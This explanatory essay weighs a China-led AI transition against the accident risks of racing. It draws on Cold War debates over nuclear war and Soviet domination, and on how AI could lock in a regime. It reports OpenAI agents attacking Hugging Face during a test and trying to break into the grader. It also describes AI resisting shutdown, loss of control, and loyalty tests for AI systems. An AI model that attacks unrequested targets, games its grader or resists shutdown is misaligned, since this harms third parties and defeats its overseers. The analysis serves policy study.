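# A China-led transition to transformative AI compared with the risks of racing

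## The comparison and its terms

Many people who accept that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous still oppose slowing its development. Their usual argument is that if the United States slowed down and China did not, China would take the lead, and that this would be worse than the added risk of an accident from not slowing down. The argument concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Racing means developing such AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, and taking less care as a result. Restraint means slowing or limiting one's own development for safety, alone or by agreement.

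Senior American officials hold some version of this view. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). President Donald Trump, arguing against slowing down, said "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026).

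The comparison depends on how bad a Chinese-led transition to transformative AI would be, how good an American-led one would be, and how much danger racing adds. Whether American restraint would give China the lead is a separate question, and these three remain even if it would.

### Where the claim comes from

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies then used that fear. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead, and the investor Marc Andreessen later called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Some of these people had contracts to win or rules to avoid, which is a reason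 to check the claim but doesn't make it false. The two writers who developed it most fully both take the dangers of AI seriously.

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on the team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), in a chapter titled "The Free World Must Prevail", he argued that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that a dictator who held it could make his rule permanent. He also argued that a lead makes safety possible. He expected the United States to rush through the most dangerous stage of development if it was only two months ahead, but thought a two-year lead would let it pause for six months at a critical moment. Once American victory was certain, he thought, Washington could offer Beijing non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return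 for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He thought a treaty before that point "fanciful".

The other is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In a February 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk, he gave two reasons for wanting to stay ahead. He doubted that China and other authoritarian states would use powerful AI well. He also feared that if two countries were nearly level, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep pushing, and neither would have time to check its work.

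These reasons are independent of each other. The worry about authoritarian use depends entirely on what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China, would do with the technology. The worry about a close race would apply to any rival, whatever its character, as long as no common authority stood over both sides. Amodei made this point himself, noting that one law can bind OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, but nothing comparable binds Washington and Beijing. In his example, a country with a two-year lead spends six months of it making its systems safe. A lead in this sense is the time a follower would need to match the leader's present systems. It improves safety only if the leader uses some of that time for safety work instead of racing on to protect the whole lead.

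Amodei acknowledged that accelerating leaves less time for care, so he preferred to widen the lead over China by restricting its access to advanced chips, though he allowed that even this "may be futile". By September 2026 he wanted to use part of the lead to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he proposed that companies improve their models more slowly, starting with outside evaluators embedded in each company and moving on to coordination among democracies and then worldwide. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that Amodei would have democracies slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the CCP, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

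The grounds he gave there differ a little from those of 2025. He wrote that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies are careful to prevent, and that if they escaped those risks they could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. The first claim is about accidents and the second is about tyranny, so each needs its own evidence. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused him of "fearmongering", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Trump also objected, but on the opposite ground that efforts to slow AI down could allow China to eclipse the United States.

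### Misalignment, loss of control and lock-in

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In 2026, for example, a large group of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei says the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the "grader", the part of the test that scored their work.

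Loss of control is the outcome in which misaligned AI, rather than any human group, decides what happens to humanity. Suppose that AI systems run a country's power grid, factories and armed drones. Their operators discover that the systems are pursuing something nobody wanted, and every attempt to switch them off fails. What happens to people after that depends on what the systems pursue. Loss of control may include extinction, but the systems might also leave people alive with no say in anything important.

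Lock-in means that nobody can displace a regime or a set of values any longer. A dictator today depends on soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd or may join a coup. Aschenbrenner argues that if obedient machines replaced the soldiers, the ruler would not have to fear a coup or popular rebellion. This kind of lock-in requires controllable AI, meaning AI that does what its operators want and lets them correct it or shut it down.

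### The outcomes

Four broad outcomes follow from these distinctions.

1. People keep control of AI, and the United States leads.
2. People keep control of AI, and China leads.
3. People keep control of AI, and the two countries, perhaps with others, share power.
4. People lose control of AI.

Each of these outcomes covers a wide range. American leadership might mean Aschenbrenner's bargain, in which the CCP goes on governing China undisturbed. It might also mean Washington using its advantage to overthrow the Chinese government, a possibility that Panickssery's *China Derangement Syndrome* describes. Shared power could come from a treaty, or from neither country pulling far enough ahead to dictate to the other. If people lose control of AI, the nationality of the company that built the system makes little difference, although it may have affected how likely the failure was.

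Most people who argue for racing treat it as obvious that American leadership would be better than Chinese leadership. In the forum post *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a writer who is a citizen of neither country asked whether anyone had written down a justification. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) One commenter replied that people seldom decide between AGI in America and AGI in China. More often, the commenter wrote, they decide between AGI in America alone and AGI in both countries, or between China getting there 6 to 12 months later and 3 to 6 months later. If that is right, many decisions about restraint are mostly choices between American leadership and shared power, and the stakes are lower than the usual framing implies.

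Whether to race depends as much on how far racing shifts the probability of each outcome as on how bad each outcome is, so ranking the outcomes doesn't settle the question. Someone who thinks Chinese rule far better than extinction can still favour racing if it greatly reduces the chance of Chinese rule and only slightly raises the chance of losing control. If those proportions are reversed, even someone who dreads Chinese rule can favour restraint.

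### What "China leads" can mean

In its mildest sense, the phrase means that Chinese laboratories have better models. The harm is limited and easy to reverse. American companies lose customers, and Chinese models spread the Chinese Communist Party's outlook in the countries that adopt them, a concern that Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, raised on a Carnegie Endowment podcast. Bauschard points out that an American company could release the best model in September and a Chinese company could beat it in October.

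China does not clearly lead even in this sense. Depending on the measure, the gap ranges from near parity to about two years. KPBS reported in September 2026 that Chinese models are often cheaper than the advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. Anthropic, in a 2026 paper on scenarios for 2028, says Chinese efforts trail closely and thinks policy could still secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic sells competing models and campaigns for chip restrictions, so it is not neutral. The American advantage is clearer in computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written when DeepSeek and Kimi K2 were the Chinese models under discussion, estimated it at about tenfold, which it equated to one or two years of progress. American security agencies say Chinese developers have kept up partly by "distilling" American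 models, or training their own systems on those models' answers. China's Commerce Ministry calls the accusation groundless and the technique common.

A Chinese lead can also mean greater world power, with more wealth, stronger armed forces and more influence over how other countries live. Better models might help China gain that power, but it may not need them. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models and putting them into factories, robots, drones and missile targeting sooner than the United States does. Panickssery compares the result to losing the Cold War, with much of the world copying Chinese institutions as it once copied American ones. This could be a catastrophe for some people, above all in Taiwan, but other states would still exist with their own laws and armies, and great powers have risen and declined before.

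The gravest sense is permanent world control, in which the CCP or its leader rules everyone and nobody can ever remove them. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes of "potentially permanent forms of autocratic repression". Permanence puts this in a different class of harm because every later generation would suffer it and no one could correct a mistake. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy for this reason. He says he does not know what the right values are, so he wants institutions that can find and fix their errors. His reasoning counts against any country locking in its values, including the United States. In a narrower case, the party becomes impossible to overthrow at home but rules no one abroad. That would be very bad for people in China but would leave the rest of the world much as it is.

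People who argue for racing often use more than one of these meanings at once. Their evidence that China might take the lead tends to concern models, where the gap is small, but the harm they describe is world domination. The argument needs a further premise connecting a lead in models to world domination.

### The assumption of a decisive advantage

That premise is that a lead in AI turns into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning superiority great enough to dominate the world against all opposition. Aschenbrenner argues that AI systems will take over scientific research, including AI research, and that military technology will then advance by a century in under a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI would then be equivalent to a lead of decades in weaponry, enough to find a rival's nuclear submarines and disarm the rival before it can fire. He thinks a few months' lead might be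 enough if progress is sufficiently fast.

His main evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had at least 20,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Amodei similarly compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The Gulf War shows what decades of technological advantage can do, but the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, and Iraq had no nuclear arms. The argument depends on how quickly better models become better weapons in the field, which neither comparison shows.

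Bauschard presses this objection, noting that drones need minerals, factories, energy, engineers, supply chains and military units, and that a high score on a test provides none of them. Aschenbrenner's answer is that AI would automate industry too, so robot factories would multiply and the leader's economy would outgrow everyone else's within a decade at most. He concedes that nobody knows what frictions would slow this down. Rivals might also act in the meantime. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics warning that China could move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed that American companies were close to AGI. The United States would have the same motive to act against a Chinese project that was about to pull far ahead.

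A decisive advantage is therefore possible, but nobody has demonstrated one. An AI system able to defeat a nuclear power would be extremely hard to restrain if it were misaligned, and Bauschard questions the assumption that its owners would still control it. Permanent Chinese rule would require systems that are this powerful and also obey the CCP. The harder it is to make such systems obedient, the less likely permanent rule by either China or the United States is, and the more likely loss of control is.

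## The Cold War debate over nuclear war and Soviet domination

Western thinkers faced a similar comparison during the Cold War, when they asked whether nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination. The slogan "better red than dead" expressed the view that it would be. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher McMahan (1986) observed that opponents of nuclear weapons tended to fear war more than they feared the Soviets, while supporters tended to fear the Soviets more. Each group dwelt on the danger it feared more and played down the other.

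McMahan added that governments never faced a straight choice between the two disasters. They chose among policies that each carried some chance of war and some chance of domination. Much of the debate was about those chances, although the slogan refers only to the outcomes.

### Russell's change of mind

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell took both sides of the debate within about a decade. In October 1945, two months after Hiroshima, he wrote in the magazine *Cavalcade* that he would prefer atomic war to "the universal domination of a government having the evil characteristics of the Nazis". He wanted a confederation of nations to use force against the Soviet Union if it refused to join. In *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, the philosopher Lackey (1984) describes this as a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war.

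In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Russell (1948) told Walter Marseille in a letter that he had then urged the countries that favoured control to form an alliance and threaten the Soviets with war unless they accepted inspection. He did not expect them to yield without a fight. Military strategists had told him that the Soviet army could overrun Western Europe, and he thought this would leave Europe "lost to civilization for centuries". He still believed that war would be worth while. Time later reported that in November 1948 he said the West must either fight Russia before it had the bomb or "lie down and say, 'Come and govern us.'"

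Scholars disagree about what to call this position. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell did publicly support a conditional form of preventive war, in which the West should fight if the Soviets refused international controls under threat of war. Lackey thinks the condition makes little difference, at least to the 1945 version, because the ultimatum required the Soviet Union to give up its sovereignty. When the BBC asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said it was "entirely true" and that he didn't repent of it, according to The Spectator (1996).

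Lackey finds a utilitarian argument behind the proposal, one that judges policies by their total consequences for everyone. Once the Soviets had atomic bombs, the argument goes, a war in which both sides used them would be likely sooner or later. A smaller war in which only one side had them would be less terrible. If those were the only alternatives, the smaller war was the better choice, and it had to be fought before the Soviets had atomic bombs.

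The argument depended on the United States being able to win such a war quickly, which it could not have done. By Lackey's count, the United States had two bombs in 1945, thirteen in 1947, and at most fifty in 1948. The Harmon report, an American study of 1949, concluded that even 100 accurately placed bombs would not cripple the Soviet army's ability to move west. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, not one American bomber completed its mission as planned. The size of the stockpile was secret, so Russell could not have known it, but Lackey faults him for not allowing for his ignorance. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years, but it still lacked a decisive strategic advantage because it had too few bombs and no reliable way to deliver them.

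The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, changed Russell's outlook on international politics, but Bone, in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, finds that his anti-Communism did not begin to soften until considerably later. Russell came to think much worse of war, especially once both sides had the hydrogen bomb, though he still did not think well of Soviet rule. In December 1954 he told British radio listeners that nothing could be more important than preventing a war with such weapons. By 1958 he held that if the choice really were between a general nuclear war and Soviet rule over the world, Soviet rule would be the lesser evil.

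Russell's reason was mainly about the future. In *Has Man a Future?* (1961), he imagined the last human pleading before the Egyptian god Osiris for the species to continue. Most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in hardship, so the pleader appeals to what people might still achieve in art, knowledge and love if they have time, rather than to past happiness. On this view, extinction is so bad partly because most of what could make human history worthwhile has yet to happen.

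### The exchange with Sidney Hook

Russell's main opponent was Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and committed anti-Communist. They argued in 1958 in *The New Leader*, an American magazine. Hook opened the debate in April with "Foreign Policy for Survival", and it ended in July, when the magazine published Russell's "Freedom to Survive" alongside Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

Hook neither wanted nor expected a nuclear war. He was convinced that none would happen if the West was prepared to defend itself with nuclear weapons. He feared the effect of the West saying in advance that it would surrender rather than fight. He argued that a Soviet government that heard this would have no reason to accept fair controls on weapons, since it could get everything it wanted by refusing them. He also denied that survival mattered more than everything else. He thought a free person might reasonably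 risk death to avoid living under totalitarian rule, and that a free society might do the same.

Hook (1962) later called it "patently absurd" to say that the West had to choose between nuclear war and surrender, since it was then doing neither. He argued that the balance of terror could continue until both sides agreed to disarm under inspection. He also warned that the West could surrender and still end up "both Red and Dead". This warning had some merit, because a Communist world could contain more than one nuclear government. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons.

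Russell replied that tyranny, unlike extinction, eventually ends. People would suffer if the Communists conquered the world, but there would still be later generations, who could loosen or overthrow the regime. Some of his contemporaries rejected this argument even when he put it to them directly. In a passage from his autobiography on the website *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he recalls his horror when Eleanor Roosevelt said in a BBC discussion that she would rather the human race were destroyed than succumb to Communism.

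McMahan gives two replies to people who would rather die than live under Soviet rule. The first, which he traces to Russell, is that they could still choose death if the Soviets won, whereas nuclear war would kill the many who would rather live. A policy of risking everyone's death in the name of liberty therefore overrides many people's choices. The second reply concerns courage. Each citizen may be willing to die for the country, but usually on the understanding that the country will survive. Even if each would risk his own life, it does not follow that all of them would risk everyone's, including the lives of people in other countries and people not yet born.

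Hook's claim about deterrence is harder to answer this way, because it concerns how likely war was, not how bad it would be. If firmness made both war and domination unlikely, Russell could be right about which disaster was worse and Hook's policy could still be the better one. Russell's best answer came in his 1959 book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, where he compared the Cold War to "Chicken", a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses face. Holding firm wins only if the other driver swerves, and if neither does, both die. Russell expected that governments might play a few times without misfortune, but that eventually neither side could bear the humiliation of giving way.

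Lackey admires the comparison but thinks Russell overlooked an important possibility, that new weapons might make war less likely. By the late 1960s both superpowers could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, partly because they had hidden missiles in submarines. Neither would have gained much by attacking first, so the standoff became safer than the one Russell had described.

### Jaspers and Schell on the two evils

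The German philosopher Karl Jaspers did not consider either nuclear destruction or totalitarian rule clearly the lesser evil. In a 1958 book on the atom bomb, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*, he argued that the bomb could end human life and that totalitarian government could make life not worth living by taking away the freedom that makes people fully human. He concluded that mere survival could not be the highest aim, and that people might have to risk human existence for freedom.

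Jaspers's comparison depends on total rule actually being total. Millions of people lived under Stalin and his successors, and many raised children, kept their faith, wrote novels in secret and told jokes about the leadership. McMahan thought it plausible that most people in Soviet-dominated countries found their lives worth living. He also thought many of the world's people might live no worse under Soviet domination than they already did, and asked whether his readers would rather be a dissident in 1980s Poland or in Iran under the US-backed Shah. If total rule leaves this much of life intact, it is hard to call it comparable to everyone's death. Jaspers's view is stronger if a regime could permanently control what people think.

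In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American writer Jonathan Schell argued that extinction differs in kind from even the largest number of deaths. The survivors of a war that kills most people can still mourn, rebuild and have children. Extinction would prevent all future generations from being born and destroy the continuing human world that gives present lives much of their meaning. Schell concluded that people must not treat a small chance of extinction as a small matter, because the stake is in effect infinite and a fraction of infinity is still infinite.

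Infinity is a poor guide to policy, however. As long as anyone can build nuclear weapons, every available policy leaves some chance of extinction, and if every such chance counts as infinitely bad, nobody can say that a 1 percent chance is better than a 10 percent chance. McMahan agreed with Schell that preventing extinction is of the utmost moral importance, but he thought that Schell had left controversial assumptions undefended. His own defence combined the loss to people now alive, the end of human culture and the value of life to those who might live later. (Derek Parfit, another philosopher, made a well-known argument of a related kind.)

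It was also uncertain whether nuclear war would cause extinction. When McMahan wrote his essay in the spring of 1983, most scientists seemed to think it unlikely. After researchers published the theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet, he added a note saying that scientists now considered extinction much more likely. His ranking did not depend on extinction, because he thought a large war would greatly reduce the number of future people and the quality of their lives even if some survived.

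### Kavka and the chance of any disaster

In 1980 the philosopher Gregory Kavka tried to settle the matter without numbers. He described nuclear deterrence as a choice between two risks. The United States could keep its nuclear weapons and run a smaller risk of nuclear war, the graver disaster, or give them up and run what he took to be a larger risk of Soviet domination, the lesser one.

The usual method for such choices is to multiply the badness of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Kavka thought nobody could do this reliably, because people had no trustworthy figures for either quantity and could at most rank the outcomes by badness and by probability. Another familiar rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Because nuclear war is the worst outcome, maximin would favour disarmament even if deterrence made war extremely improbable,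 which Kavka also found implausible.

He proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle in their place. When people can only rank the outcomes and their probabilities, it is rational for them to choose the option with the lowest total probability of disaster of any kind. He thought this favoured deterrence, because war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament.

McMahan pointed out a gap in this reasoning. Each policy can lead to either disaster, so there are four probabilities. Even if war under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament, deterrence also carries a risk of domination, and disarmament a risk of war. Kavka needs a second assumption, that war under disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. Without it, the rankings do not determine which policy has the lower total risk of disaster. Two sets of invented figures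 illustrate this, assuming for simplicity that at most one of the disasters happens.

| | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, deterrence | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Case A, disarmament | 2% | 20% | 22% |
| Case B, deterrence | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Case B, disarmament | 1% | 12% | 13% |

Kavka's first assumption holds in both cases, since 10 percent is less than either 20 or 12 percent. Deterrence has the lower total in case A, and disarmament does in case B. McMahan thought case B's pattern quite believable. A disarmed United States would give the Soviets little reason for an all-out attack, and supporters of deterrence often warned that small weaknesses in American forces could let the Soviets coerce a surrender even with deterrence in place.

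Kavka's principle also does not account for how much worse one disaster is than the other. In case A, disarmament lowers the chance of war by 8 percentage points and raises the chance of domination by 19. Disarmament therefore causes less expected harm if war is more than about 2.4 times as bad as domination (19 divided by 8), but the principle recommends deterrence even if war is a thousand times as bad.

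McMahan proposed instead that people should accept a policy that makes the much worse disaster less likely, even if it makes the lesser one more likely, provided the increase is not significantly greater than the decrease and there are no other serious drawbacks. The more the two disasters differ in badness, the larger the increase they should accept. He used this rule to argue that unilateral nuclear disarmament, combined with strong conventional forces, would be better than deterrence as the United States then practised it. He did not claim it would be the best policy, and he saw much to recommend a small arsenal meant only to deter nuclear attack, at least as an interim step.

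Both men admitted limits to their rules. Kavka conceded that if war under deterrence was very likely, there was little hope of avoiding disaster altogether, and limiting its severity mattered more. McMahan conceded that keeping the deterrent might be rational if disarmament made Soviet domination almost certain. Much of their disagreement therefore depended on the probabilities of war and Soviet domination, which Kavka had hoped to avoid relying on.

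### Lackey's count of expected deaths

In his 1982 article "Missiles and Morals", summarised in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985), Lackey compared the most likely kind of nuclear war under each policy. He took this to be a war in which both sides fired if the United States kept its deterrent, and a one-sided Soviet attack if it disarmed. He estimated that the two-sided war would kill at least fifteen times as many people.

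Let *N* be the number of deaths in a one-sided attack and *q* the chance of such an attack under disarmament. A two-sided war then kills 15*N*, and its chance under deterrence is *p*. Deterrence leads to fewer expected deaths only if 15*pN* is less than *qN*, or *p* is less than one fifteenth of *q*. If the chance of a Soviet attack on a disarmed America was 30 percent, deterrence had to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 2 percent. Even if such an attack was certain, deterrence had to keep that chance below about 6.7 percent. Lackey did not believe that deterrence made war that much less likely, so he concluded that it failed the utilitarian test.

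This calculation counts only deaths, but supporters of deterrence also feared nuclear blackmail, in which the Soviets would threaten to destroy American cities and get their way without firing. Lackey discussed blackmail in the original article, but the fifteen-to-one ratio leaves it out. If domination without war was the most likely result of disarmament, the ratio would compare two things that both sides might avoid and omit the main harm of disarming.

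Kavka, one of Lackey's critics, published "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament" in 1983. His earlier work already contains the serious objection that nobody had reliable estimates of these probabilities. Lackey needed only to judge whether one was more than fifteen times the other, which is easier than estimating either. But people who disagreed about Soviet intentions could easily have estimates that differed by a factor of fifteen.

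McMahan gave blackmail more weight than the ratio alone would suggest, but still thought it a limited danger. A Soviet nuclear threat would probably drive the United States to rearm and other countries to build their own bombs. Even if a threat succeeded, the Soviets would have to try to govern a vast and hostile country. These points make Soviet domination under disarmament less likely, but McMahan admitted that he could only speculate about how much disarmament would increase its probability.

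Lackey later raised an objection to deterrence that does not depend on the total number of deaths. The five countries he counted as practising deterrence in the mid-1980s held about a third of the world's population. The other two thirds bore the risk of a nuclear winter and could not impose a comparable risk in return. A gamble can be unfair to people who have no say in it, even if it looks acceptable to those who choose it. The same objection applies to an AI race, since loss of control would also affect countries that were not racing.

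### What hindsight can settle

Events seem to favour Hook, though nobody knows what would have happened under another policy. The West kept its nuclear weapons, no nuclear war took place, and the Soviet state collapsed in 1991. Weiner (2023) notes that accounts of the Cold War often say the superpowers avoided direct war because of the danger that any confrontation might get out of control. The United States never disarmed, so the chance that the Soviets would have attacked or blackmailed it if it had remains as uncertain as it was in 1982.

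The absence of nuclear war during the Cold War is only weak evidence that the risk was small. Suppose the chance of nuclear war was 2 percent in each of the 42 years between the first Soviet atomic test and the Soviet collapse. The chance of avoiding one for the whole period would still have been 43 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it would have been 96 percent. Someone who first thought these two rates equally likely should, after 42 years without nuclear war, put about 69 percent on the lower one. That is a real shift, but it is still quite possible that the world was lucky. Also, if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be left to look back, so survivors will always find that their ancestors avoided extinction.

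The near misses of the Cold War suggest that luck may have helped prevent nuclear war. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed data from a training exercise into the live system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Much depended on his judgement during those few minutes, at a time when relations between the two countries were very bad. Because people caught the errors, these cases can also be read as proof that safeguards worked.

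The Soviet collapse also gives Russell some support, because it shows that a long and brutal dictatorship can end. But it doesn't show that a worldwide Soviet regime would have ended. The Soviet Union had richer and freer rivals, which a world government would not have had. Its citizens could see how people in those countries lived, and it had to match their armed forces.

Some of the fears that drove the competition later proved mistaken. In the late 1950s American policymakers came to believe that the Soviet Union was ahead in nuclear missiles. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* recounts how this supposed "missile gap" pushed the United States to build more missiles, and how it became clear in the early 1960s that the United States was in fact ahead. Russell describes an earlier case from the Second World War, in which Western scientists hurried to build the atomic bomb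 because they thought Germany must be well advanced towards one, and learned after the war that the Germans were nowhere near success. He did not blame the scientists, since they could not have known and a Nazi bomb would have been appalling.

These examples show that frightened governments can overestimate a rival for years. This mistake is itself harmful, because the rival sees the resulting build-up and has good reason to respond. The examples do not prove that worries about Chinese AI are equally mistaken, and Chinese companies do make capable models.

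### Where the analogy with AI breaks down

Nuclear weapons have no aims of their own and remain under human command, so a government that wants to dismantle them can do so. People can launch them by mistake, which was one of McMahan's main fears, but a misaligned AI system might also try to prevent its owners from correcting a mistake. Deterrence, moreover, works by threatening leaders who want to live and who can order their forces to hold back. After a loss of control over AI, there may be no leader who can give that order.

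AI can also cause harm at an earlier stage than nuclear weapons. The superpowers kept thousands of warheads for decades without firing them, so Hook could argue that being ready to fight made fighting less likely. Companies racing to build AI don't leave their systems unused in the same way. They build them to run them, and a system may cause harm while its developers are still testing it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did so during a test. The nearest counterpart to Hook's argument is Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's claim that a lead gives the leader time for safety work. That approach requires the leader to slow down at some point, whereas nuclear deterrence never required anyone to use the weapons.

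Building weapons also added to nuclear danger, so the contrast isn't complete. McMahan describes how each superpower continued its research for fear that the other would discover something decisive first. Early work on missile defence led both sides to develop missiles with several warheads, which made each more afraid of a surprise attack. This part of the nuclear experience applies quite directly to AI.

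Restraint by one country reduces risk less in AI than it would have in the nuclear case. Lackey's and McMahan's arguments for disarmament relied on the fact that a two-sided nuclear war needs two armed sides. If the United States had given up its weapons, the worst kind of war would have become almost impossible, whatever the Soviets did. But if the United States stopped building advanced AI and China carried on at full speed, a Chinese system could still escape control and harm everyone. American restraint would remove the risk from American systems and might ease the pressure on Chinese developers to hurry. Its benefit therefore depends on how China responds and how careful Chinese developers are.

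The last difference weakens Russell's strongest point. He could reasonably expect Soviet rule to end, because earlier dictatorships had ended. If AI made lock-in possible, that expectation would no longer hold. Tyranny could then be permanent, which Russell thought was true only of extinction, and Jaspers's comparison would be much harder to dismiss. But people would still be alive under such a regime, and many might find their lives worth living, as McMahan thought most people under Soviet domination did.

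## How advanced AI could make a regime permanent

Dictatorships have ended when leaders died and their successors changed course, when soldiers and officials stopped obeying, when subjects revolted, and when rival states invaded or outcompeted them. According to the theory of lock-in, advanced AI could let a ruler guard against all of these. The philosopher William MacAskill compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. The comparison rests on the claim that history is easy to change early on and becomes rigid later, which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious.

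### Why dictatorships have ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether the totalitarian regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao were short-lived by nature or by accident. He concluded from the historical record that it was largely by accident. Totalitarian regimes try to remake human behaviour through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Merely authoritarian governments, he noted, have often lasted a long time.

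Nazi Germany fell after 12 years because it lost a war. Caplan saw no serious internal opposition to Hitler, whose generals had wanted a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and Communist rule was very secure even while they were starving millions of people.

Stalin's and Mao's successors changed course. Nikita Khrushchev kept the structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy and let people resume relatively normal lives. Mikhail Gorbachev took over the Soviet Union in 1985, and his moderate reforms escalated until the state collapsed in 1991. Caplan thought the Soviet leadership could have prevented this by considering only hard-liners for the post.

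He traced much of this softening to the example of richer and freer countries, which led senior officials to lose faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then stop learning from other countries and eventually fall so far behind that they could remove it at little risk.

There are few cases to learn from, and Caplan counted the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one. Succession may also matter less for ordinary dictators, because a ruler who never grows old can still lose power in a coup. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged.

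Removing one danger to a regime does little to prolong it if several others remain. Suppose, for illustration, that a regime faces five independent dangers, each with a 2 percent chance of ending it in any year. It would last about 10 years on average. Removing one danger would raise that average to about 13 years, and removing four would raise it to 50. To be permanent, the regime would have to remove all five, or come very close.

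### Keeping a ruler's values after his death

A ruler can write down his wishes, but after his death nobody can ask him about a case he never considered. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would solve this problem by preserving a mind that can answer, such as a digital copy of the ruler's brain or an AI system that had questioned him at length about hard cases. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). If Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, or train a close imitation of it, every member of the Politburo, the police and the army could have been a copy or imitation of him.

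The stored mind has to survive undamaged, which ordinary engineering can largely ensure. Suppose a random fault corrupts a given piece of data with probability *p*. If the regime keeps three copies and uses the majority version, the result is wrong only when at least two copies fail, which happens with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. When *p* is 1 in 1,000, the chance of error is about 3 in a million with three copies and about 1 in 100 million with five.

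This calculation assumes that faults are independent. But a meteorite that hits a data centre would destroy every copy inside, so the regime would have to spread its copies around the world and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide disaster or deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

An AI system stored without errors might still stop being loyal. To be useful, it has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns could shift its values, as experience does in people. *AGI and Lock-in* describes several ways to detect or prevent this. The regime could put copies of the system through simulated crises, including chances to betray it, without telling them whether the crisis was real. It could also inspect the system's internal computations for signs of deceit, and often reset the system to a state that had passed every test.

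For a difficult decision, the regime could restart several copies of the original system, give each a different summary of the facts and compare their judgements. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. A regime that was still worried could forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress, so that its systems rarely had to handle anything new.

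Most of these precautions are slow and expensive. A company racing its competitors might skip them, but a regime with no competitors could spend the time and money. It would also need only AI of roughly human ability, because it could ban anything stronger. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore expect the regime's alignment problem (making AI pursue the intended goals) to be easier than the general alignment problem. They think it is probably solvable with enough time and investment, but nobody has solved it yet.

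### Replacing soldiers, officials and workers

No dictator can police a country alone. Aschenbrenner's point about soldiers who refuse to fire applies equally to clerks, judges, engineers and tax collectors, who can resign, leak documents or ignore an order. If AI systems did this work and obeyed reliably, the regime would no longer depend on the consent of so many people.

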